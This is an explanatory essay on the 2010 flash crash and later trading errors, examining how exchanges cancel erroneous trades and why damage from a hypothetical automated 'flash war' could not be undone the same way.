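# Undoing errors made at machine speed: cancelled trades after flash crashes and irreversible damage in war

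## Flash crashes, flash wars and the question of undoing damage

A flash crash is a very fast fall in market prices, driven partly by automated trading and followed by a quick recovery. The best-known one hit the United States stock market on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Writers on military technology have since used it as a model for a flash war, a hypothetical escalation between opposing automated military systems that happens too fast for people to stop. Both involve programs that react to one another at high speed. Exchanges have ways of undoing bad trades afterwards, but armed forces have few ways of undoing an attack.

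At 2:40 p.m. on the day of the crash, shares in the consulting company Accenture stood at $41.01. Minutes later, Financial Planning reported, 19 trades of 100 shares each went through at one cent, all within ten seconds. The buyers paid $19 for stock that had been worth about $78,000, but they did not keep it because exchanges voided every Accenture trade below $16.40, according to the magazine's *Accenture CFO on Flash Crash*. The shares ended the day at $41.09. In a post apparently written that same day, the blog Crossing Wall Street reported that Nasdaq had said it would cancel hundreds of trades.

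Seven years earlier, during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The defence analyst Paul Scharre reconstructs the accident in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). The Patriot's software misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have marked the Tornado as friendly failed, and the human operator accepted the software's classification and approved the shot. This was also a clear error, and investigators established how it had happened, but the crew's deaths could not be reversed the way an erroneous trade can be cancelled.

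### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs' first account, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), came out twelve days after the crash. It begins by describing a bad but unremarkable day, with news of the European debt crisis pushing prices down since the morning. According to Fortune (2010), the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen about 3 percent before the plunge.

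At around 2:32 p.m., one large trader began to sell E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500. The buyer and seller of an E-mini agree on a price for the index at a later date, and whoever loses pays the other the difference between that price and the actual one. Investors can therefore bet on the whole market, or insure against its fall, without trading shares. This trader was insuring against a fall. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton put the order at 75,000 contracts, worth over $4 billion, in *Crash Cart* (2010).

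A computer program carried out the sale in about 20 minutes, though a sale of that size would normally have taken several hours. Scharre notes that the firm could have had the program take price and time into account, but did not. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), drawing on the regulators' final report, explained that the program sent more sell orders when trading volume rose. High-frequency traders, firms whose own programs buy and sell within milliseconds, bought much of what the program sold at first, then resold it almost at once. This trading back and forth added to the volume, which could prompt the original program to sell still more.

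By 2:45 p.m. sell orders for E-minis far outnumbered buy orders, and some of the most active traders had partly withdrawn. The market was short of liquidity, meaning people willing to trade in quantity near the current price. The shortage spread from the futures to individual stocks, and prices in both markets fell more than another 5 percent within minutes. At one point the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that the plunge had "briefly" erased $1 trillion in market value.

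The E-mini then rebounded after an automatic five-second pause in trading. Fortune places both the S&P's plunge and its recovery between 2:45 and 3 p.m. Later papers give the event a longer time span. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the indices falling and rebounding in less than half an hour, while *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) gives about 36 minutes. Most shares moved with the index, and about 86 percent of securities never traded 10 percent or more below their 2:40 p.m. price. The rest fell further, a few of them to a cent.

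Figures for the size of the fall also vary, from 5 percent to nearly 10 percent. Most of the difference probably arises because the larger figures include the market's losses before 2:30 p.m.

The causes are harder to settle. In May the regulators' staffs had six working hypotheses. They had found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a "fat finger" error (a mistyped order, the rumour on the day), but could not rule these out. The final report, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (30 September 2010), traced the start of the crash to the automated E-mini sale. The next day Chilton still held that there was "no one culprit", since the market had been nervous and short of buyers before the sale.

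In April 2015 the US Justice Department indicted a London-based trader for manipulating the market with high-frequency algorithms. The CFTC's head of enforcement called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders that preceded the crash. Scharre reviewed the dispute in early 2016 and concluded that several factors had probably combined to cause the crash, and that automated trading had at least made the fall worse. The evidence supports this conclusion better than any single-cause explanation.

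The military comparison depends on what caused the crash. If programs interacted by accident, the crash resembles two air defence systems misreading each other. If a manipulator provoked it, it more closely resembles an enemy learning how a system reacts and deliberately triggering that reaction. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, and he allows that both accident and manipulation may have contributed to the 2010 crash.

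### Who can stop a system, and when

Scharre sorts automated systems by what a person can do while they run. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval, so the human is "in the loop". In supervised autonomous operation, the machine keeps going unless a person stops it, and the human is "on the loop". In fully autonomous operation, nobody can watch and intervene in time, and the human is "out of the loop". Scharre's example is a household thermostat while the owner is away, who finds out whether it worked on coming home. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without a person choosing each one.

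The arrangements these labels describe can fail in practice. The Patriot that hit the Tornado was in semi-autonomous mode, and its operator approved the mistaken shot. A little over a week later, another Patriot crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The track was false, probably caused by electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was in an automatic firing mode and would therefore fire. The missile struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

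In principle, humans supervised stock trading in 2010, but the programs moved too fast for their supervision to have much effect. Scharre compares the supervisors to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car at highway speed, who is in effect a passenger despite having a steering wheel.

Scharre compares such cases by their damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on what it is armed with, how fast it engages, how much ammunition it carries, how far it reaches and how long the correction takes. Human control helps by shortening that time. He credits the Patriot operators with regaining control quickly and keeping single errors from turning into mass fratricide.

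But damage potential measures the harm done by the time a system is corrected, without subtracting what people can repair afterwards. If an exchange voids the trades, nearly all of that harm may be undone, so the measure overstates the final loss. It is close to the final loss when a missile has hit an aircraft. Two systems with the same delay before correction could therefore leave very different amounts of lasting harm.

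### How the crash became an analogy for war

An early use of the phrase "flash war" appears in Defense One's essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (April 2015), written as governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. It discusses the flash crash alongside two other machine errors. One is a false Soviet missile warning in 1983, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to pass on. The other is a price war on Amazon, in which one bookseller's program always set its price at 1.27059 times its rival's, while the rival's program always set its price at 0.9983 times the first. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.268, and at that rate a hundred-dollar book passes $23 million after some 52 rounds. Neither program was malfunctioning when the price of a copy of *The Making of a Fly* reached $23.6 million.

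The essay applies this to two countries whose cyber defences strike back automatically. Each defence treats the other's counterattack as a new attack, and the exchange spreads to more networks. People who notice what is happening still face a dilemma, because the side that stops first leaves itself exposed. The essay mentions recovery only when it calls the market's collapse "severe but temporary".

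Scharre's longer treatment in 2016 concentrates on speed, competitors who hide their algorithms from one another, and the lack of any referee in war who could call a halt. His account of the crash covers the fall but not the rebound or the voided trades. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), written for a wider public in Foreign Policy, he points out that circuit breakers can take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly and that battlefields have no such fail-safe. He adds, "Flash crashes are bad enough; a flash war would be downright disastrous," but doesn't explain why a flash war would be so much worse. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* likewise draws the parallel to show how automation makes it harder to step in.

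*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes how a flash war could happen. Rival states, each afraid of being too slow, automate retaliation. One system mistakenly detects an attack and strikes back immediately, the other side's system retaliates, and the war is over before anyone understands how it began. The paper notes that the market recovered quickly from the 2010 flash crash, but the harm from a flash war could be catastrophic.

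Two works from 2025 distinguish flash crashes from flash wars by what is at stake. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie write that market crashes "only affect money", and they give the example of stocks that dropped to a cent and recovered within minutes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the crash killed no one. Both statements are fair, but the difference between losing money and losing lives does not settle which losses can be undone. Many investors who sold at the bottom never got their money back.

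*Preventing a flash war* (2025), the most detailed proposal for applying the lesson of the 2010 flash crash to war, hardly covers recovery. Kyle Brown, an army officer, Julian Gould, a mathematician, and Jesse Hamilton, a lecturer in military ethics, wrote it for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. They treat the crash as a case of feedback between programs and between programs and people, and derive from it a battlefield version of the circuit breaker, a rule that halts or limits automated action when a set threshold is crossed. They mention "approximately $1 trillion in market losses" but not that most of these were reversed within the hour.

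If the 2010 flash crash did limited harm because something halted it, then a good enough circuit breaker would make automated combat about as tolerable as automated trading. But if it did limited harm largely because prices recovered and exchanges cancelled the worst trades, then a military circuit breaker that worked just as well would not undo the destruction that happened before it tripped. The 2010 crash involved both a halt and a recovery, and writers who compare flash crashes to war have mostly studied the halt.

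These sources all present a flash war as a possibility, and none reports a confirmed case. In the real military incidents they cite, the Patriot shootdowns and the false alarm of 1983, one side's system misread its surroundings, and no opposing automated system was responding to it. These incidents are evidence that such systems make lethal or nearly lethal errors, but the evidence for runaway exchanges between automated systems comes from markets and booksellers.

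### Four meanings of recovery

"The market recovered" can mean several things, and they leave different people with a loss.

Trade cancellation, which traders call busting or breaking a trade, is an exchange's decision to void a completed trade because its price was clearly wrong. When the Accenture trades were cancelled, the sellers got back their shares and the buyers got back their $19. An exchange can do this because shares are entries in accounts, which it can reverse, and because it has authority over both parties.

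A price rebound is the return of prices towards their earlier level through new trading, without any trade being voided. An investor who held Accenture all afternoon was eight cents a share better off at the close than at 2:40 p.m. The rebound didn't help people who had already sold. If they sold at, say, $20, the price was above the $16.40 line, so the sale stood and the buyer gained from the later rise to $41. Most of the trillion dollars came back through the rebound, and investors who kept their shares had lost it only on paper. Hendrycks and his co-authors mean a rebound when they write of the market's recovery. For the one-cent stocks that Grey and Segerie show, prices rebounded and exchanges also voided the trades at the bottom.

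Cancelling a trade is one form of restoration, which means returning something to its earlier state. It restores ownership, just as reloading a wiped computer from a backup restores its data. The recoverable fraction, r, is the share of an error's damage that people later undo, from 0 for none to 1 for all. It is close to 1 for a voided one-cent trade and 0 for the death of an aircrew.

Compensation is payment for a loss without restoring what was lost. A government that shoots down an ally's aircraft can pay for the aircraft and compensate the families of the crew. Such payments may be a legal or moral duty, and they may help preserve the alliance, but they do not change r. If they counted as recovery, almost any error would look reversible to a state rich enough to pay for it.

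## How exchanges cancelled trades after a crash

At three seconds past 8:00 a.m. one day in June 2009, someone bought 200 shares with the ticker SDK at $399.99 each. The buyer complained at 8:04 to Nasdaq, one of the two largest American stock exchanges. By 8:09 staff had cancelled the trade, and the buyer no longer had to pay almost $80,000. These times come from a sample log of erroneous-trade complaints at Nasdaq.

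A complaint about a mistaken trade gives the time, ticker, number of shares and price, the side the complainant was on, and a reason for thinking the trade was a mistake. The exchange tells the other party, generally within 30 minutes, and can ask both parties for written evidence. An official then compares the price with a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before the disputed one. New York Stock Exchange Rule 128 classed a trade as clearly erroneous if its price differed from the reference price by a set percentage or more. The official doesn't have to find out how the mistake happened.

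In the same log, a sale of 30 shares at two cents each stood despite the seller's complaint. The reason is not in the log, but the seller had waited 78 minutes to complain, and exchanges normally allow 30 minutes. In another case, the buyer and seller agreed to cancel the trade, which is listed as a "mutual break".

Exchanges usually cancel trades before any shares or money have changed hands. A trade is at first only a binding promise. The CFTC and SEC explain in their preliminary report that a clearing corporation matches the two sides' records and prepares instructions, while a depository, which holds shares in bulk, records their ownership on its own books. The final exchange of shares for money, called settlement, came three business days after the trade in 2010 and has come one business day after it since May 2024.

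An exchange that voids a trade before it settles only has to cancel a promise, so it does not have to recover money that the seller has already spent. The buyers of the one-cent Accenture shares still owed their $19 when the exchanges cancelled the trades. Not everything stays in place until settlement, though, because a buyer can resell the shares within seconds.

On the evening of 6 May 2010, the main clearing corporation for shares delayed its end-of-day processing, largely because exchanges had cancelled so many trades. Its members still made all their payments on time the next morning.

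### The cancellations of 6 May 2010

Exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to the preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC. The final report puts the number of shares involved at about 5.5 million. Exchanges cancelled about one in 400 of the trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. At 2:40 p.m. prices, the shares in the cancelled trades would have been worth $212.4 million. That is about 0.02% of the trillion dollars that the market briefly lost, so cancellation dealt with only the most absurd prices.

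Many of the absurd prices were stub quotes, which are offers to trade at prices that the firm making them doesn't expect anyone to accept. Market makers are firms that commit to offering to buy and sell a share throughout the day. In 2010, a market maker that wanted to stop trading could nominally meet this duty by offering to buy at one cent or sell at nearly $100,000. But a market order, which tells a broker to trade at whatever price is available, will be filled at a stub quote if no better offers remain. Some investors had left stop-loss orders, which turn into market orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level.

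Accenture's best bid fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Within one second, some buyers paid a cent for the stock and others paid more than $30, which is good evidence that the lower price did not reflect anyone's view of the company. Other prices jumped. Shares in the auction house Sotheby's, which had traded at around $32 at 2:00 p.m., sold for $99,999.9999. Of the cancelled trades, 7,416 were at five cents or less and 3,560 were above the 2:40 p.m. price, so cancellation helped buyers as well as sellers.

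The figures for individual exchanges also suggest that stub quotes contributed to the broken trades. Nasdaq handled 28.8 percent of trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. and 59.3 percent of the broken ones. BATS, which did not refresh stub quotes, handled 16.5 percent of trades in that period but only 5.3 percent of the broken ones. The regulators' staffs thought this might explain BATS's low share but wanted more study. In November 2010 the SEC approved rules that ended stub quotes by requiring market makers to quote within a set distance of the market price.

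The losing side included short sellers as well as small investors. Short sellers sell borrowed shares and must buy them back later. Their trades made up about 70 percent of the sales at stub prices between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m., and about 90 percent in the next five minutes. A short seller who received a cent for a $40 share faced a loss of almost $40, and cancelling the trade removed that loss.

The exchanges worked with FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, to decide which trades to void. They set the threshold at 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40 p.m. For an ordinary error in one or a few stocks, the threshold was typically 10 to 20 percent. Accenture's last price was $41.01, so a sale at $16.39 was void, while a sale at $16.81, or 59 percent down, was final and left the seller $24.20 per share worse off than before the crash. In exchange-traded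 funds (ETFs), whose shares trade on an exchange and represent a basket of other assets, 1,148 trades between 50 and 60 percent down also stood.

Exchanges had a reason to set the line high. When a whole market is falling, a price 15 percent down may be real, and people who buy at that price provide demand that the market lacks. If exchanges void those purchases, fewer people will buy in the next crash. But this argument doesn't justify 60 percent in particular. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, fell by 36 percent in about three and a half minutes and was back above $60 a minute or so later. It is hard to believe that the company's value fell by a third and recovered that quickly, but exchanges let the trades at the lowest prices stand.

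About 1,160 of the broken trades, or 6 percent, didn't meet the 60 percent threshold for cancellation because they were closer to the 2:40 p.m. price. Nearly all of them took place after 3:00 p.m. and above that price. Some may have been cancelled under the ordinary rules, since exchanges had broken an average of 118 trades a day in the preceding weeks.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

The exchanges already had written rules for cancelling trades before the crash. Seven months earlier, the NYSE had amended its rules to provide "transparency and finality" and to make decisions consistent between exchanges, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2009). But the rules left room for judgement in unusual circumstances, so nobody trading on the afternoon of 6 May could have known what cutoff the exchanges would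 use to decide which trades to cancel.

In June 2010, the SEC published an NYSE proposal to replace the paragraph on unusual circumstances in its rule on cancelling trades with one on events involving twenty or more securities (SEC, 2010). The exchanges adopted rules of this kind on a trial basis that September and repeatedly extended the trial. Earlier versions of the rules had generally given an exchange more discretion over cancelling trades, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE National, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2019).

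CODA Markets' *Clearly Erroneous Trade Policy*, the policy of a private trading venue, sets out thresholds that follow the exchanges' scheme:

| Type of error | Main session | Outside the main session |
|---|---|---|
| Share price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Share price above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Share price above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| Five or more securities | 10% | 10% |
| Twenty or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

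The threshold rises with the number of securities, probably because a sudden 10 percent drop is less likely to be a mistake, and more likely to be a response to bad news, when a hundred shares fall together than when one falls alone. For leveraged funds, which multiply the movements of an index, the exchange multiplies the percentages by the same factor.

If the 30 percent threshold had applied on 6 May 2010, with 2:40 p.m. as the reference time, exchanges would have voided Accenture sales at or below $28.70. They would also have voided the lowest-priced Procter & Gamble trades and another 4,340 ETF trades. A seller can still miss a fixed threshold by a cent, but traders at least know where it is before they trade.

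These percentages now matter less for most shares during the main session, because price bands prevent trades far from the recent price. The SEC published an amendment to the NYSE's rule in September 2022 that took account of this (SEC, 2022). The NYSE kept cancellation in the main session mainly for trades that the bands fail to stop, for example because of a technical failure.

Exchanges still use this arrangement in 2026. In July, the Texas Stock Exchange, TXSE (2026), circulated rule text that covers another problem, an incorrect reference price. For example, if a company splits each of its $100 shares into two, the price should fall to $50, but comparing new trades with the old price would make them all look like errors. The same problem can arise when a share resumes trading after a pause without an auction to set a new price. If the reference price clearly differs from the share's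 theoretical value, an official may choose another reference price and apply the thresholds to that.

### What cancellation requires

Exchanges could void 20,000 trades after a single afternoon partly because they already had a shared record of them. Markets processed more than 17 million share trades between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m. on 6 May, and each left an entry with a time and a price. A seller could dispute whether a price was absurd, but not whether the trade had taken place. Exchanges could also use the record to identify the firm responsible for settling each side of a trade.

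The exchanges also needed a reference price, and they used the price of the last trade at or before 2:40 p.m. They had authority over both sides of a trade, because brokers accept an exchange's rules when they join it and the SEC oversees the exchanges. Finally, buyers could return the shares undamaged, since selling a share in Accenture for a cent does not change the share itself.

A missile strike on an aircraft does not meet the last of these conditions. Hostile states also lack a common authority whose rulings both accept, which would be an obstacle even if the damage could be repaired.

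Knight Capital, an American trading firm, met all five conditions on 1 August 2012 but still had to keep most of its trades. According to the SEC's order against the firm, its automated router was processing 212 small customer orders. Knight had not installed new software on one of its eight servers, and old code on that server kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the time it stopped sending orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

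Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error. Nobody acted on them, though the SEC acknowledged that Knight had not designed the messages as alerts.

International Business Times' *NYSE Trading In Technical Crash; Volume Explodes* reported that the NYSE's operator announced at 10:41 a.m. a review of trades made between 9:30 and 10:15. The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks. According to The Intercept's *The Half Billion Dollar Glitch* (2016), it considered itself "hamstrung" by SEC rules that kept it from cancelling the rest.

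Under the rules, exchanges judged each trade by its price, and most of Knight's prices were ordinary. A program can make a ruinous mistake by buying a million unwanted shares at $30.10 when the market price is $30, even though that price is not absurd. The sellers had done nothing wrong, and they may already have used the money to buy something else.

Knight therefore had to reverse its position through new trades, selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold short. This got rid of the unwanted holdings but cost the firm more than $460 million, almost none of which it could recover. Much of that money went to the traders on the other side, so the market as a whole lost far less than Knight did.

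So the sixth condition for cancellation is that an outsider can recognise the error from the trade alone. Exchanges are good at cancelling a one-cent sale because anyone can see the price is wrong, but they don't cancel ordinary-looking trades when the error was making too many of them.

The NYSE's Berkshire Hathaway error of 3 June 2024 made it harder to rely on the record and the reference price. The company's Class A shares had closed at about $627,400 the previous Friday. Shortly before 10 a.m. on Monday, they appeared to trade at $185.10, a fall of more than 99.9 percent. The exchange attributed the error to a technical problem with the price bands, which reach traders through a data feed that the exchanges share. Trading halted in about 40 stocks.

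The NYSE then voided all trades in the Class A shares made between 9:50 and 9:51 a.m. at or below $603,718.30, and allowed no appeal. This cutoff was only about 4 percent below Friday's close, compared with 60 percent in 2010. Part of the shared data had failed, but officials could go back to earlier prices that nobody disputed.

The ruling cancelled the trades made at the false price but not the later purchases that people made because of it. Some customers of Interactive Brokers, an online broker, saw Berkshire Hathaway at $185 and placed market orders to buy during the halt. When trading resumed, the orders went through at prices as high as about $742,000, or 18 percent above Friday's close. The broker asked the NYSE to void these trades too, but the exchange refused. Interactive Brokers took over many of the positions from its customers and told investors that the episode had cost it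 about $48 million.

### The cost of reversible trades

Cancellation can also cause losses, especially for firms that hedge. Suppose an ETF traded at $50 before a crash and has fallen to $18, while the shares it represents still trade at $45. A trading firm buys 1,000 units of the ETF and simultaneously sells short the same basket of shares. If the market moves, a loss on one half, or leg, of the position is offset by a gain on the other. The firm expects a profit of about $27,000 when the two prices converge.

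Now the exchanges cancel every trade made more than 60 percent below the earlier price. That voids the firm's fund purchase, which was 64 percent down, but not its short sale, which was 10 percent down. The firm no longer owns the fund but still owes the basket, and the market has recovered to $49, so buying the basket back costs $4,000 more than the firm received for it. The cancellation has caused a loss on a trade that would have helped pull the fund's price back to a sensible level.

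FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the final report on what firms considered when deciding whether to keep trading on 6 May 2010. One risk was that exchanges would break trades, "leaving their firms inadvertently long or short on one side of the market". Firms also worried that their price data might be wrong, that they would breach their own risk limits, and that their systems could not handle the volume. In response, some widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and others withdrew some of their offers or stopped bidding altogether.

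These explanations came from the firms themselves, after the crash, and don't show how much of the withdrawal was due to the fear of cancellation. A firm that stopped buying out of panic might prefer to blame the cancellation rules. But a firm that bought at 30 percent down had good reason to fear cancellation, because the usual threshold was 10 to 20 percent and the exchanges had not yet settled on 60.

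ETFs were most exposed to this problem, because their prices stay close to the value of the underlying assets only while market makers can buy one and sell the other. Exchanges cancelled trades in 27 percent of ETFs, compared with about 1.4 percent of all other securities. The preliminary report lists market makers' difficulty in hedging as one of several possible reasons ETFs were the worst affected, along with stop-loss orders and trouble in the connections between exchanges.

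The regulators' joint advisory committee took the point further in its recommendations, which the CFTC released in February 2011. It argued that fast markets make traders uncertain, and that uncertain traders withdraw or sell, which deepens a fall. The committee objected that unclear rules about which trades will be broken add to this uncertainty. A firm that knows the threshold for cancellation in advance can at least avoid buying beyond it.

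The futures market already had such a mechanism in 2010. The exchange that runs the E-mini would not cancel trades within six points of a reference price, a "no bust" range of roughly half a percent either side at the time. If a chain of stop-loss orders would have carried the price outside the range, the system paused trading for a few seconds, as it did at 2:45 p.m. on 6 May. Traders could hedge within the range without worrying that the exchange would cancel one leg of the hedge, but they also could not get a mistaken trade cancelled there.

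## Why prices rebounded and which losses remained

The worst of the disorder in share prices was over by 3 p.m. on 6 May 2010. According to FOW, the exchanges and FINRA agreed on which trades to cancel only after the market had closed, so the cancellations cannot have caused the recovery. They also covered only a tiny part of the lost value. Prices recovered because people bought shares again at higher and higher prices.

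According to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points that day and closed down 348. It was already down about 2.5 percent, or roughly 270 points, at 2:30 p.m. The plunge after that therefore erased about 730 points, and the index had regained about nine tenths of them by the close. Some of the remaining loss may have been a sensible response to the day's bad news from Europe.

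### The five-second pause

The rebound began in the futures market. Standing offers to buy E-minis on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had fallen from about $6 billion that morning to $58 million by 2:45 p.m. High-frequency traders were still active, trading more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds, FOW reported, but they bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7 percent in that time.

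At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010?*, explain that traders could still enter, change and withdraw orders during the pause, but the exchange did not match any. When sellers far outnumber buyers in continuous trading, a selling program uses up each new offer to buy as soon as it appears, and the price drops to the next-highest offer. During a pause, offers to buy can accumulate.

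Terrence Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, told the Senate banking committee that the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes, a rise of almost 4 percent.

The large seller kept selling while the price recovered. Its program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. and sold the other 40,000 by 2:51. So the rebound came from an increase in buying large enough to absorb those sales. *The Flash Crash*, a research presentation based on the exchange's trading records, divides the buyers into two groups. Opportunistic traders first bought the unwanted contracts at very low prices. Fundamental buyers, who wanted to hold the contracts for longer, then bought and pushed the price up.

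The timing suggests that the pause helped. A slide that CFTC and SEC staff (2010) showed at a joint meeting later that month dates the start of the rebound to the pause. CME Group, which owns the exchange, points out that futures stopped falling at that moment while share prices kept dropping. But CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and a mechanism that responds to steep falls will often act near the bottom of a fall that was about to end anyway. Nobody can say how much of the recovery the five-second pause caused, because there was only one crash and it can't be rerun without the pause.

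Lee and colleagues argue that trading safeguards may have made the fall in shares worse because they did not act together. For five seconds, share traders had no current futures price to go by. Meanwhile, the New York Stock Exchange was switching individual shares into a slower mode of trading, each at a different time.

### How the recovery reached shares

Traders called arbitrageurs link the two markets. If the futures price implies that a basket of shares is worth $41 and the basket costs $39, an arbitrageur can buy the basket, sell the futures and collect $2 when the prices converge. During the fall, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which spread the decline to the stock market. Once futures turned upwards, they could profit by doing the reverse, buying shares and selling futures.

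Some shares recovered later than others. After the E-mini hit its low at 2:45:28, 3M kept falling for 19 seconds, Procter & Gamble for nearly two minutes and Accenture for almost two and a half, according to the times given by Lee and colleagues. Many firms had programs that shut down when prices moved too far, and their staff had to decide whether to switch them back on. Some firms traded by hand in the meantime but could handle only a few stocks. Some told the regulators they had feared that a cataclysm had happened and they had not yet heard about it.

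That fear was reasonable. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so a rebound depends on whether the expected profits have changed. If the fall had been the first sign of a war or a bank failure, the shares might really have been worth less, and investors needed a little time to find out that there was no such news. Nothing had happened to Accenture's clients or contracts between 2:40 and 2:47 p.m., so anyone who had thought the shares worth about $40 had good reason to buy at $20.

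Lee and colleagues write that buyers came in once some shares were "stupid cheap" and prices then moved back towards what the companies were worth. The CFTC and SEC minutes of the May meeting describe two shares whose bids rose as fast as they had dropped, including one share that had fallen to almost nothing.

An earlier simulation by Lee and colleagues suggests that this kind of recovery needs a mixture of traders. In their artificial market, some programs followed price trends and other investors bet on prices returning to normal. Once trend-followers passed a threshold between 60 and 80 percent of participants, orders piled up on one side and the market broke down. The threshold in a real market may be quite different, but the same problem can arise there, because a falling price attracts buyers only if enough traders consider something besides the price.

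### Wealth that moves and wealth that disappears

Suppose a share is worth $40, and its owner sells it during a crash to someone who has $20 in cash. The price then returns to $40.

| | Seller has | Buyer has | Total at market prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | a share priced at $40 | $20 | $60 |
| Just after the sale | $20 | a share priced at $20 | $40 |
| After the rebound | $20 | a share priced at $40 | $60 |

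The total falls by $20 and then recovers, but the trade moves $20 of wealth from the seller to the buyer. Apart from fees, no wealth is destroyed. If a $40 machine burns, nobody gains what its owner loses.

The middle row also shows why reports of crashes cite such enormous sums. A market's value is the total value of every share at its latest price, including shares nobody is selling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., people traded about $56 billion of shares, while the market's value briefly fell by a trillion dollars. Most of that fall came from lower prices for shares whose owners didn't trade.

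A trader who bought or sold at the wrong price is left with a definite loss once the price rebounds. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading arm describes a small example from May 2018. The firm should have bought and sold the same 3.5 million shares for a client in a closing auction, but only an order to buy 2 million went through, which pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, leaving the firm with a $2.7 million loss, while those who had sold to it at the inflated price kept their gains.

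Investors who have borrowed may not be able to wait for a rebound. Suppose an investor owns 100 of the $40 shares and has borrowed $2,500 against them. At $20 the shares are worth $2,000, which is less than the debt, so the broker's program sells them all, which is called forced liquidation. The investor has lost $1,500 of their own money and still owes $500. If the price returns to $40 two minutes later, the buyer has gained $2,000, and the investor has missed a rebound that would have erased the whole loss.

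Such transfers destroy wealth when they break something that was working. Bankruptcy consumes money in legal and administrative fees and can scatter a capable staff. Knight Capital avoided bankruptcy after its 2012 error only because others rescued it, and a competitor soon bought the firm (Min and Borch, 2022, *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*). A failed hedge can do similar damage if it forces a sound business to cut back.

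Lost trust is harder to measure. MarketWatch wrote that the 2010 crash had rattled investors' confidence, but did not say by how much. If people who have seen shares sell for a cent stay out of the market, companies must offer better terms to raise money, and may have to keep doing so long after prices have recovered.

### Who paid in 2010

FOW's figures allow a rough estimate of the losses from trades that exchanges did not cancel. About 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 98 percent of them within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, so at most 40 million traded at worse prices. Exchanges cancelled the trades in about 5.5 million of these, mostly those beyond the 60 percent threshold. That left trades in up to 34.5 million shares at prices 10 to 60 percent off. If these shares were average in price, at about $28, the losing traders lost at most about $580 million in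 total. These losses remained after prices rebounded, though they were less than a thousandth of the trillion dollars in the headlines.

Small investors were vulnerable. Brokers often pass their customers' orders to wholesale firms, which normally fill many of them without using an exchange. On 6 May many of these firms sent the orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few remaining buyers. Someone with a stop-loss order could sell near the bottom without making any decision that afternoon.

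Professionals lost money too. High-frequency traders in shares were net sellers while prices fell. The fund behind the large E-mini order also lost money by selling so quickly. Its sale was worth $4.1 billion, so each 1% by which it lowered its own average price cost it about $41 million.

### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

Twelve years later, a trader at Citigroup's London arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order, which covered 349 stocks in 13 countries, came to $444 billion.

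The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, found that the screen helped hide the mistake. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 in place of the index price and showed a total of −58 million. The trader saw the expected number and carried on. A window then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode the warnings that could be overridden.

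Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of the order and passed the other $189 billion to a program meant to sell it in small pieces over the day. Further controls suspended most of those sales. The trader noticed the error about ten minutes after selling began, when they saw a large and fast-growing bet against European shares instead of the intended bet in their favour. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the program had sold $1.4 billion.

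An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent within five minutes, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. The paper loss reached €300 billion at one point, according to a Bloomberg figure repeated in Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024). That was more than 200 times the value of what Citigroup sold.

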